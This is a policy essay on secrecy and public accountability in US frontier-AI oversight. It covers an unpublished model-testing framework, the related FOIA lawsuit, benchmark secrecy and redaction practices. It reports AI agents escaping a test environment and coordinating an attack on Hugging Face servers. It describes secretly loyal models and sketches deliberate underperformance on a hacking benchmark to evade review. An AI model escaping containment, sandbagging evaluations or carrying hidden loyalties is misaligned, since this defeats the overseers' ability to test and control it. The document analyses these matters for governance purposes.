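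Some of the security measures depend on letting more people check a company's work. The tipping-off argument is about foreign spies, but Davidson and colleagues worry most about insiders, especially senior executives. They want several people to review the code and separate teams to control different stages of training. They also suggest taking a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short number calculated from its weights that changes if the weights do. Nobody can reconstruct the model from the fingerprint, so a company could publish it, and inspectors could later check that nobody had tampered with the weights. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal a loyalty that someone had added during training.

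Keeping information from rivals can conflict with checking a model for secret loyalties. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, teams with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only ask the model questions did not. But a rival could also learn how to build the model from its training data and code, and each additional auditor might leak them.

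Another illustration shows how many people might be enough. Suppose each person with full access has a 20% chance of noticing and reporting a plot, and a 1% chance each year of leaking secrets to a rival. If they act independently, the chances are as follows.

| People with full access | Someone reports the plot | Someone leaks to a rival within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 5 | 67% | 5% |
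| 20 | 99% | 18% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 63% |

Letting twenty people know about a secret decision, rather than one, exposes almost every plot, and expanding the group to a hundred mostly helps the rival. But if all twenty owe their jobs to the plotter, they may all keep quiet. When Davidson and colleagues can't recommend publishing information, they want a company to share it with many of its employees, government officials, independent experts and legislators from every major party.

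Davidson and colleagues propose a similar compromise for sharing dangerous abilities. They would give powerful hacking tools first to the people who protect critical systems, and would have several government bodies oversee military AI without sharing it widely. They strongly advise against leaving any such ability with one person or organisation.

### Whether a rival's victory would be worse

A defender of secrecy can accept all this and reply that a rival's victory would be worse. If an authoritarian state got far ahead in AI, its rulers might dominate other countries and stay in power indefinitely. Americans can at least vote against their own government. Forethought grants that protecting democracy "only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition" and prefers safeguards that don't slow the government's use of AI much.

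How far this reply justifies secrecy depends on how much secrecy changes the outcome. Suppose that hiding a piece of information cuts the chance of a rival's lasting dominance from 20% to 18%, but raises the chance that a group at home entrenches itself from 3% to 6%. If the rival's rule would do 200 units of harm and the domestic group's would do 100, secrecy prevents 0.02 × 200 = 4 units of expected harm and causes 0.03 × 100 = 3, so it is barely worthwhile. If it cut the rival's chance by only one percentage point, it would prevent 2 units and do more harm than good.

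The case for secrecy therefore depends on what is being hidden. Stolen model weights might save a rival years of work, and keeping them secret does little to help anyone seize power at home, as long as several people control access. Hiding who may use the most powerful models would hardly slow a rival, but it could greatly help someone plotting to seize power. People often cite the danger of a rival's victory to defend secrecy in general, though it is a much better argument for protecting weights.

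The reply also assumes that a domestic usurper would rule better than the foreign government. Someone who had just used AI to overthrow a democracy would be a poor choice of ruler. A foreign intelligence service could also try to plant a secret loyalty in an American model, and a company that let only a small group inspect its models would be less likely to find it.

### Whether openness would help plotters at home

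Domestic plotters can read public documents too. An officer who learned that a new model could take over military drones might start thinking about a coup, and a description of the safeguards would show the officer what to get around. Davidson and colleagues expect many would-be usurpers to be opportunists, who act only if they get an easy chance.

However, the people they worry about most are company heads, presidents and senior officers, who already know what the models can do or can demand to be told. Secrecy mainly leaves everyone else unprepared. Plotters also benefit from confusion, because coups often succeed by convincing soldiers and officials that the outcome is already certain. Legislators and officers are harder to fool if they know who controls which systems.

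The worry is much more reasonable for an unpatched flaw in military software, or for the exact signs that a monitoring system looks for. A junior plotter might not know these details and could use them immediately. A company can announce that several people must approve any use of a model without safeguards, while keeping secret how it detects attempts to evade the rule.

### Whether judges and legislators can tell

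In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), the political theorist Rahul Sagar doubts that courts and legislatures can do much about the abuse of secrecy. Judges seldom know enough to dispute an official's prediction of harm, so they defer. Legislators can read secret documents, but only in private, so voters can't tell how well they oversee officials. Sagar concludes that the most effective check is often an official who leaks. Because leakers may be mistaken or have selfish motives, he considers a leak justified only under strict conditions. For instance, it must reveal wrongdoing on clear evidence without doing disproportionate harm to security, and the leaker should come forward by name.

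Aldisert gives this some support, writing that it was nearly impossible to know which small details would have interested a Soviet spy fifty years earlier. But even without knowing that, Kirkpatrick could have checked whether an accident report was mostly about engine maintenance, and he could have asked the Air Force to point out the dangerous lines. American judges have handled secret evidence in criminal trials under a 1980 law that lets them approve unclassified summaries in its place. They still tend to defer to officials, but they don't have to accept or reject a secrecy claim in full.

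Kirkpatrick's order also shows how a court can discourage unnecessary secrecy without judging whether a secret is justified. The government could withhold the accident report, but it would then lose the case. If the report had been vital to security, $225,000 would have been a small price for protecting it. A similar rule already applied in criminal cases, where the government sometimes has to drop a prosecution to protect a secret. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend that rule to lawsuits against the government. If it had, some people with weak cases might have won money because the evidence against them was secret. Officials hiding something serious might also have been happy to pay with public funds.

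Sagar is more persuasive about legislators. Wyden understood the phone-records programme but could not tell voters about it, and they learned of it only from a leak. But if AI systems take over most of the work in secret agencies and AI laboratories, fewer people will be able to leak. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers train AI systems to alert outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup, but a system secretly loyal to the plotter would not do so.

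## The unpublished US framework for testing frontier models

The Protect Democracy Project is suing four federal agencies to obtain the rules under which the US government tests frontier models before their release. Officials have gone through the contents of the seven-page main document with several AI companies. They refuse to publish it, although the presidential order that called for it doesn't make it secret.

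### What Executive Order 14409 requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, and the Federal Register published it three days later as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to set up a secret test and a voluntary framework.

The test is a "classified benchmarking process" that measures how well AI models can hack. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop it together. A model that reaches a certain threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting CISA and two White House offices, among others. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

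Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and it helps the government choose those partners. They get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure. The public may have to wait longer than 30 days, because the partners' early access comes after the government's. The order states that nothing in its section on the framework authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

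The order uses the word "classified" only once, to describe the benchmarking process. Axios reads it as covering the threshold too, which is natural because the same clause deals with both. The clause on the framework doesn't mention classification.

### The halt to CAISI's publications

The order gave CAISI no role of its own. On June 9, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, questioned this in a June 26 letter to two White House officials (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He welcomed the NSA's expertise and took the risk of foreign theft seriously. But he argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American companies avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

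The halt was only partial, since CAISI later published assessments of several Chinese models. NIST is also inviting comments until February 22, 2027 on the centre's draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability AI gives its users. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the renamed centre still leads "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may threaten national security. An unclassified evaluation can stay unpublished, though, and the centre may be losing some of its independence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

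### The June restriction on two Anthropic models

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), so everyone lost access, including Americans. Mythos 5 came back first for trusted partners chosen by government agencies, which did not publish the partners' names or the selection criteria. The bureau lifted all controls on June 30.

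The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) explains that the restriction apparently followed another company's warning that foreign adversaries could get round the models' limits on finding software flaws. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the company was apparently Amazon, and objects that the decision was not based on any formal test or agreed threshold. The new classified benchmark could hardly have been ready by then.

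The legal basis was also doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argued that export-control law was a poor fit, because a model's future answers don't exist yet and the bureau has said that "potential access" to something is not a release. In May 2025, the bureau had also rescinded a rule that would have created a category for controlling model weights.

Officials had good reason to hide the method of bypassing the safeguards until Anthropic had fixed the problem, but much less reason to hide the standard they were applying. Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, and some people suspected that the restriction was a punishment, which the administration's allies deny. If there had been a public rule, outsiders could have checked the decision against it, and that might have cleared the officials.

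### From the framework to the lawsuit

On August 3, a White House official told reporters that the framework had been complete by the August 1 deadline, but would not reveal its contents. The official said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, officials reviewed the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The title quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

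People briefed on the meetings disclosed some of the framework's contents to Axios' *Scoop*. They said it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. The models stay in high-security environments while officials from several parts of the administration review them. During the review, few employees may use the models, and detailed logs record who does.

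Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework and related records on August 7. Ten days later the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that handled much of the work, replied that it would need more than 20 days because its resources were limited. Protect Democracy sued on September 1, arguing that developers release new models every few weeks, so the information could be out of date before an ordinary request succeeded. The complaint excludes the classified benchmarks and thresholds from the request.

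That month the White House science office released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly all the substance blacked out. The pages did show that the office's director and the government's chief technology officer took part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, documents identifying the trusted partners, the legal authority for the programme, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. GOLD EAGLE, which the order also requires, is a clearinghouse through which companies and the government coordinate fixes for software flaws.

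On October 30 the National Cyber Director's office refused to release anything further. In a letter that also covers the other three agencies, it listed 30 records totaling 60 pages and concluded that no part of them could be separated out for release (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*, 2026).

| Records withheld | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged discussions |
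| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | Privileged discussions |
| 28 messages telling AI laboratories which partners officials had cleared, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

Bot Mutiny, writing on November 6, had found no court ruling on these grounds.

The national security ground applies only to information that officials have properly classified, and in August an official implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or they may have classified only a few lines, which they could black out before releasing the rest. The 2015 law mainly protects information that companies share with the government, so it fits the messages about partners better than a framework that officials wrote.

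The draft order is the strangest item on the list because the government offers it as the record of its legal authority. Lawyers' advice to a president is often privileged, for reasons unrelated to foreign rivals. But the government could name the laws it relies on without releasing any advice, and it is hard to see how Beijing could use that information.

### The best case for secrecy

Officials have given fairly brief reasons for keeping the framework secret. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that its defenders cited national security and said the document was still changing. According to the October letter, disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security", and the list of partners comes from confidential customer lists. None of this shows what a rival would do with the framework's seven pages.

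A better argument for secrecy is that a developer could use a good hacking test to train a model to hack, because the test is a collection of difficult problems with a reliable way to check the answers. If the NSA built some of the problems around software flaws that only it knows, publishing those problems would also reveal the flaws to attackers.

American developers could also cheat by deliberately scoring low, which would spare them the review. Suppose, for illustration, that the benchmark has 200 tasks, the threshold is 120, and a new model can solve 130. A company that had seen the tasks could train the model to fail 11 of them. The model would then score 119 and escape the review, while remaining just as good at hacking everything else. This is a sound reason to hide the tasks, though it has more to do with cheating than with tipping off foreign rivals.

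The review itself creates risks. For up to 30 days, government employees have access to a model that nobody outside its developer has used, and knowing where they keep it would help a thief. A list of trusted partners could also lead spies to an easy target, such as a small electricity company with early access to a powerful hacking tool and only two people working on security.

These arguments apply to different pieces of information. For the general public as the audience, the five premises come out roughly like this.

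| Information | Rival lacks it | Rival could do harm with it | Secrecy would keep it from the rival | Harm exceeds the cost of secrecy | No partial disclosure would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold | Mostly | A little | Only in part | Doubtful | No |
| Procedure | Partly | Very little, apart from security details | No | No | No |
| Criteria for partners | Probably | Very little | Perhaps | No | No |
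| Names of partners | Mostly | Yes | For a while | Perhaps, until general release | No |
| Results for a model | Until release | Some | For a while | Sometimes | No |

### The benchmark tasks

The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark tasks, and the critics mostly accept it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation of technology, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Protect Democracy didn't ask for the benchmark.

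As with CAISI's HijackEval test, secrecy works only if the developer can't record the questions. The secure environments that Axios described should help prevent recording.

Officials could still describe the benchmark without revealing the tasks, as CAISI did. They could publish the kinds of attack it covers, the number of tasks and how reliable the scores are, so that outsiders could notice what is missing.

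The order calls for a test of what a model can do, which is different from what it will do without being asked. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy points out that independent evaluators don't know whether the framework tests for this kind of behaviour. Officials could tell them in a sentence, and it's hard to see how the answer would help China.

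The response to that incident also shows how much people can publish about AI hacking. OpenAI released a 37-page technical report within about six weeks. On the same day, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis of about 1,300 records of the AI agents' work. They described how roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and found that some 700 had joined the attack. Other developers could use these findings to look for the same behaviour in their own systems. The reports explain a failure and don't provide training problems, so they are a precedent for publishing findings but not benchmark tasks.

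### The threshold

If the threshold for a covered model were 60% on the benchmark, rivals and the public would learn almost nothing from that number without seeing the tasks. To be useful, the announcement would have to compare the threshold with something people know, for example by saying that the framework covers any model at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. A rival would then learn what worries American officials, but it could probably have guessed that.

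Developers might respond to a published threshold by building models that score just below it. As with red lines for sabotage, this matters only if the threshold is set too close to the danger. Outsiders are more likely to point out a badly placed threshold if they know where it is.

Rivals may be able to estimate the threshold for review even if it stays secret. The government worked with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July, and Google announced that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. If officials review one model but not a slightly weaker one, the threshold probably lies between them. Companies' announcements will narrow that range with each release.

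Secrecy harms developers more than rivals. A company planning a release needs to know whether to allow an extra month. It can ask the government, but Theresa Payton, a White House technology official under George W. Bush, told Mitchell that nobody really understands what would put a model in the "penalty box".

The reported definition of a covered model makes this worse. The order defines one by its hacking ability, but the framework reportedly adds that the model must be closed. An American open-weight model could therefore be better at hacking than a covered model and still avoid review. There may be a good reason for this, since nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release and the framework is meant for models that companies control. But one could argue that open-weight models need testing before release more than any others, and Mitchell reported that officials were considering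 adding them. Whether to include them is a policy question that people can debate without knowing any of the benchmark tasks.

If the framework really doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", it contains no precise threshold for a rival to learn, and officials have a lot of discretion. To check how they use it, outsiders would need at least a list of the models officials had placed under the framework, which the government could publish after each release.

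### The procedure

The case for secrecy is weakest for the procedure. The 30-day limit is in the public order, and Axios published much of the rest, which was likely to leak, within days of the framework's completion. People at various companies who know about a document can talk to reporters or to a foreign intelligence service. If there are 50 of them and each has a 5% chance of talking to a reporter, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

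A rival could also do very little with the framework. Under the earlier test for disclosure, suppose there is a 50% chance that the rival lacks the procedure, a 10% chance that it would act on the information, and a possible loss of 10. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.5. These numbers are illustrative, but the possible loss would have to be enormous to outweigh the value of catching one serious mistake in a rule for all the leading American models. The exception is how officials store the models and watch for theft, and officials could black out those details.

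The framework is still changing, but that is a poor reason to keep it secret. Governments often publish drafts and ask for comments, as the former CAISI is doing with its guide to uplift. Officials could date each version and publish a new one when the rules change. Readers could then also see what had changed and ask whether a particular company had wanted it.

A better defence is that the framework is voluntary, so it needs less publicity than a law. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only", and the Brennan Center expects developers to fear legal and financial retaliation if they release a model without government approval. The June directive to Anthropic gave them some reason to be afraid, but it relied on a separate power, so it doesn't prove that the framework itself is compulsory. According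 to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), a bill from Senator Mark Warner would replace the framework with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties.

Secrecy about the procedure also favours large companies. Twenty-eight organisations from left and right wrote to Trump on September 9, asking the government to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, while accepting that it might need to withhold some portions (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They warned that sharing the framework only with the largest AI companies could help those companies shape the rules and strengthen their hold on the market. Many smaller developers probably aren't covered yet, so for now the secrecy harms them mainly by making it hard to plan. They would be much worse off if Congress made the current framework law before they had seen it.

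The organisations also reminded Trump that Congress was working on AI legislation and needed to see the framework. Protect Democracy (2026) filed an article with the court warning that a process based on White House discretion could "harden into the permanent structure of frontier AI governance". This mild form of entrenchment can happen without anyone planning it, because companies and agencies build their own procedures around a system. By the time the public sees the rules, they may be hard to change.

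### The trusted partners

Officials had begun clearing partners by June 25, more than a month before they finished the framework. Either they already had criteria or they were deciding case by case, and the public can't tell which.

The choice matters because early access is valuable. A bank that gets a strong hacking model a month before its competitors can use that month to find and fix flaws in its own software. *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), by the nonprofit Protect Democracy, accuses the administration of having used regulation to make companies compete for favours. Whether or not the accusation is fair, secret criteria would make favouritism easy to hide.

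A spy would learn almost nothing from a rule requiring partners to run a hospital or a power grid and pass a security inspection. Publishing the rule would also let a company that officials rejected find out why, and improve its security if that was the problem.

The names are more sensitive because, as noted above, small companies with weak security could become targets. AI laboratories also have a commercial interest in hiding their customer lists from each other. Until the model is on general sale, officials could publish how many partners they had cleared in each industry and give the full list to the relevant committees in Congress. After that, early access no longer makes a partner a special target, so officials could publish the names unless a company had a good commercial objection.

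Foreign governments would like to know whether they can be partners too. Conner (2026) raises this question in *The Many Open Questions* and also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. Britain's AI Security Institute tests many American models, so it would need to know about such a ban. Keeping one secret from Britain, an ally, would achieve little because the institute would notice as soon as the models stopped arriving.

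### The results

A rival that read the government's results for an unreleased American model would learn how far ahead the United States was, and might try harder to steal that model. The case for secrecy is therefore fairly good before release but much weaker afterwards, because anyone can then pay to use the model and test it, although the safeguards may hide some of what it can do.

CAISI published hacking scores for three American models in its assessment of GLM-5.2, a month after the reported halt. If those scores were safe to publish, officials need a specific reason to withhold similar scores produced by the new benchmark. They might say that its tasks are closer to real military operations, and that even a total score would reveal something about what the NSA can do. That is possible, but they could still publish a description of the result, such as "better than any earlier model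 at attacking company networks".

Even a result that has to stay secret for a while doesn't justify hiding the decision based on it. When the Commerce Department restricted the Anthropic models in June, it could have announced that someone had found a way round their safeguards, which law it was using and what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted, without describing the method.

### One official who sets the standard and applies it

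Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that even people who accept a secret benchmark may want somebody to check it. Under the order, the director of the NSA sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. Liu objects that nobody outside the process has the expertise and the authority to catch a mistake.

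Under the order, three agencies develop the benchmark, and the director has to consult several other officials but needn't follow their advice. The sentence that gives the director the decision could refer to the threshold, to individual models or to both. A published framework would presumably clarify which.

The NSA is an understandable choice. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* credits it with some of the government's deepest technical talent in this field. But OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to do the evaluations. The NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, so a month of access to the world's best hacking model could help it with more than safety testing. The order requires limits on how the government uses the models, but those limits aren't public.

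To address this, Liu proposes bringing in research centres that the government funds but doesn't run, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They would assess the evaluation standards, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Liu concedes that an extra step would take time and resources. Liu also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for the trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

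Using assessors with security clearances would answer most of the tipping-off argument, because more skilled people would look for mistakes while the tasks stayed secret. The weakness in Liu's proposal is that the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and already funds several of the centres, would choose the assessors. They would be independent of OpenAI and Anthropic but not entirely of the NSA, whose work they would be checking. They would be freer to criticise the NSA if another department chose them, or if they also reported to a committee in Congress.

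The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, is more concerned with who controls the process. Writing in June, before the framework existed, it asked who would do the testing. CISA had lost a third of its staff, and the Treasury knows about threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead the government's work on AI. It also asked who would have the final say if officials and the developer still disagreed when the 30-day review ended. The Brennan Center worried about outside influence too. David Sacks, who had left his job as White House AI adviser in March, reportedly persuaded Trump to delay the order, and dropped his opposition after officials cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

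A government can say who does the tests, and what happens on the thirty-first day, without helping a rival. The Brennan Center wants Congress to settle such matters by setting testing standards and defining who is responsible for what. It notes that only Congress could create and fund an independent testing authority. That would take a long time. The lawsuit may bring results sooner, though they would probably be more limited.

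The Freedom of Information Act expressly allows the judge to read the disputed framework in private, an option the Supreme Court discouraged in the *Reynolds* case. The judge may still defer to the officials. But the framework is only seven pages long, and a judge shouldn't need expertise in hacking to see whether every line describes a military secret.

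## Which decisions can be made openly, and how far

A judge who reads the White House framework line by line will be testing premise 5, the claim that no partial disclosure would keep most of the benefit of full disclosure at less risk. That claim is often false, because officials can publish part of a decision, publish it later, or show all of it to a few people. But each method has weaknesses, and for a few secrets none of them is safe.

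### Kant's test and the police raid

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that a political action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public. He imagined a large state that wants to annex a small neighbour whose land splits its territory in two. The large state can't announce this policy, because the small states would unite against it. Kant took that as a sign that the policy is unjust.

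Applied literally, the test would forbid a lot of reasonable secrecy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of police who announce the date of a raid on the mafia. The mafiosi would hide and the raid would fail, but that doesn't make the raid unjust. The police can pass the test by stating a more general principle, such as "we raid criminal gangs without warning". But Kant never explained how general a principle may be, and almost anything passes if the principle is general enough. "We do whatever national security requires" would cover the FBI's anonymous letter to Martin Luther King.

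The philosopher David Luban suggested asking why publicity would defeat a policy. The defeat counts against the policy only if it would come at least partly from people with good moral grounds for resisting. A police raid announced in advance fails because criminals want to escape, which is no objection to the raid. If the FBI had announced COINTELPRO, its covert program to disrupt domestic political groups, people would have objected that the police shouldn't sabotage lawful politics.

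Luban's question applies well to the tipping-off argument, which can justify hiding a policy from a rival who would use the knowledge to do harm, but not from voters who would vote against it. However, the same secret can keep a policy from both. A plan to sabotage a Chinese laboratory would fail if the engineers there heard of it, and it might also fail if Americans heard of it and didn't want to risk a war.

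### Second-order publicity

Kant's test is hypothetical, so an official can pass it without publishing anything. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson examined what officials should actually disclose. Citizens can't hold officials to account for policies they don't know about, yet some policies that citizens want would fail if officials disclosed them. Officials can reduce this conflict by revealing a policy after it has served its purpose, or by revealing its general form and hiding the details. For instance, drivers know that the police use unmarked cars but don't know which ones.

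In either case, Thompson wanted citizens and their representatives to be able to debate whether the secrecy is justified. Second-order publicity requires that the rules on secrecy also be decided and justified in public. The published charter for handling software flaws largely meets this standard. Executive Order 14409 partly meets it, because it openly classifies the hacking benchmark but gives no reason for withholding the testing framework.

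The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick took almost the opposite view. He thought that secrecy could sometimes make an otherwise wrong action right, and that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret. He reasoned that if everyone accepted that lying is occasionally justified, people would lie far too often. An official might similarly worry that publishing the grounds for secrecy would encourage other officials to invoke them too often. But if the grounds are secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials already do.

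Public rules might be enough to make a secret decision legitimate. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* connects the problem to what philosophers call content-independence, the idea that people have reason to obey a legitimate authority whatever it tells them to do. Citizens might accept a secret decision made under public rules as they would a jury's verdict, without hearing the deliberations. But they still need some way to find out whether the officials followed the rules.

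### Programmes whose existence is secret

Second-order publicity is hardest to apply when the existence of a programme is sensitive. Suppose a government has got into a foreign AI laboratory's network through one of the laboratory's suppliers. If the government admits it has any programme against that laboratory, the laboratory's engineers will start searching for the breach. Even a blacked-out page would tip them off if its heading revealed the programme.

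In the 1970s, the CIA refused to confirm or deny that it had records about the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship it had used to recover part of a sunken Soviet submarine. American agencies still give "Glomar responses" to some requests for documents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the rule behind them can be public, because people can debate when an agency may give this response without learning what records it has. The agency must also give this response when it has no records, because if it said "no records" whenever that was true, refusing to answer would reveal that it had some.

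US law treats the Pentagon's most secret programmes similarly. The defence secretary may leave some of them out of the usual reports to Congress and tell only the chair and the senior opposition member of each defence committee. The law is public, so people can object to the category without knowing which programmes it covers.

But a public rule doesn't show whether officials obey it, and COINTELPRO could have carried on for years under a sensible one. Congress could publish a list of things no hidden programme may do, such as targeting domestic political groups, and make every hidden programme expire after two years unless judges or legislators renew it. It could also publish the number of programmes if there are enough of them, because a rival would learn much less from a rise from 40 to 41 than from a rise from zero to one.

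### Redaction with stated reasons

When a document's existence isn't secret, officials can publish it with some passages redacted. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has an unusually clear rule for such redactions. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and every frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a new model. A developer may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. The published version must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as those concerns allow, and the developer must keep the redacted text for five years.

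SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its future is uncertain because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

An omission is much more useful to readers if it is labelled. With a label such as "trade secret: number of chips used in training", they know what is missing and can argue about whether it matters. But the company writes its own labels, and it can make them very vague if it thinks clearer ones would reveal too much. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but will seldom know which omissions to investigate. "Trade secrets" is also a much broader reason for withholding information than the danger of tipping off a rival state.

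Someone who has read the whole document can check the labels. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the unredacted text of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's review (2026) covers both Anthropic's argument and the redactions made for the public version.

### Delayed release

American officials who classify a document are supposed to set a date or an event after which it stops being secret. For AI, an event is often better. An unreleased model's hacking score can become public when the model is released, whether that takes three weeks or a year.

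Officials who choose a date for publishing have to weigh its benefit against its harm, both of which shrink with time. In the earlier numerical test, publishing an item had a benefit of 30 from corrected mistakes and an expected harm of 45, so officials kept the secret. Suppose the benefit halves every six months, because the decision gets harder to correct, and the harm halves every three months, because the rival is catching up anyway. After about three and a half months, both are 20, and from then on publishing is better than keeping the secret forever. The best time to publish is after about nine and a half months, when the benefit exceeds the harm by the most, at 10 to 5.

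If the benefit of disclosure fades as fast as the cost, no publication date makes disclosure worthwhile, because the cost is always one and a half times the benefit. Delay works at least as badly for decisions that nobody can reverse. If a government bombs a foreign data centre and publishes its reasons a year later, voters can punish the officials responsible, but it is too late to prevent the war.

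### Overseers who may not speak

Legislators who can read secret documents may be able to stop a decision in time, but they can't tell voters what they have read. This is one reason Sagar has doubts about them.

American senators have some power to make secrets public. They can't be prosecuted for what they say in Congress, and Senator Mike Gravel relied on this in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing. Since 1976 the Senate has also had a procedure for disclosing a secret over the president's objection, which it has apparently never used. Both options are far too drastic for an ordinary disagreement about an AI test.

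Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee uses a milder method, publishing its reports with asterisks where it has removed something at the government's request. In October 2019 it sent the prime minister, Boris Johnson, a report on Russia. The government did not clear it for publication before the December election, and the public did not see it until July 2020. But the committee's chairman, Dominic Grieve, could complain about the delay during the campaign because the report's existence was public.

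Legislatures could let their overseers always disclose a few things, such as whether they have seen the evidence and whether it supports officials' public claims. One such statement about the House report's classified annex would have helped readers decide how far to trust the findings. A rival would learn almost nothing from it unless officials were bluffing.

### Outside evaluators who may publish

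AI companies have recently started letting outside evaluators work inside their offices and publish what they find. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not share everything, because some information would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. It was therefore giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The team has six people, and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

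The power to redact proved very important. On November 5, after an 11-week study, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covered how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

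METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

Redaction had mattered less in the spring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Redaction may have mattered less because that report was about AI agents going rogue inside the companies, and evidence on this is probably less useful to competitors than evidence on how a company speeds up its research.

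Anthropic said it was removing information that could accelerate other AI developers. Some of those developers are Chinese, so the argument about tipping off rivals is strong here. For example, if METR's evidence showed how Anthropic gets AI systems to run experiments, a rival could copy the method.

The argument for secrecy is weaker against sharing a document with a few people than against publishing it. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White (2026) refused on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He asked for a copy in confidence by December 11, arguing that a good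 reason not to publish something "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to a committee.

Byrne is right, though Anthropic could fairly worry about leaks, particularly since members of Parliament cannot be sued for reading a document aloud in the Commons. Anthropic could reduce the risk by inviting members to read the report in a supervised room without making copies.

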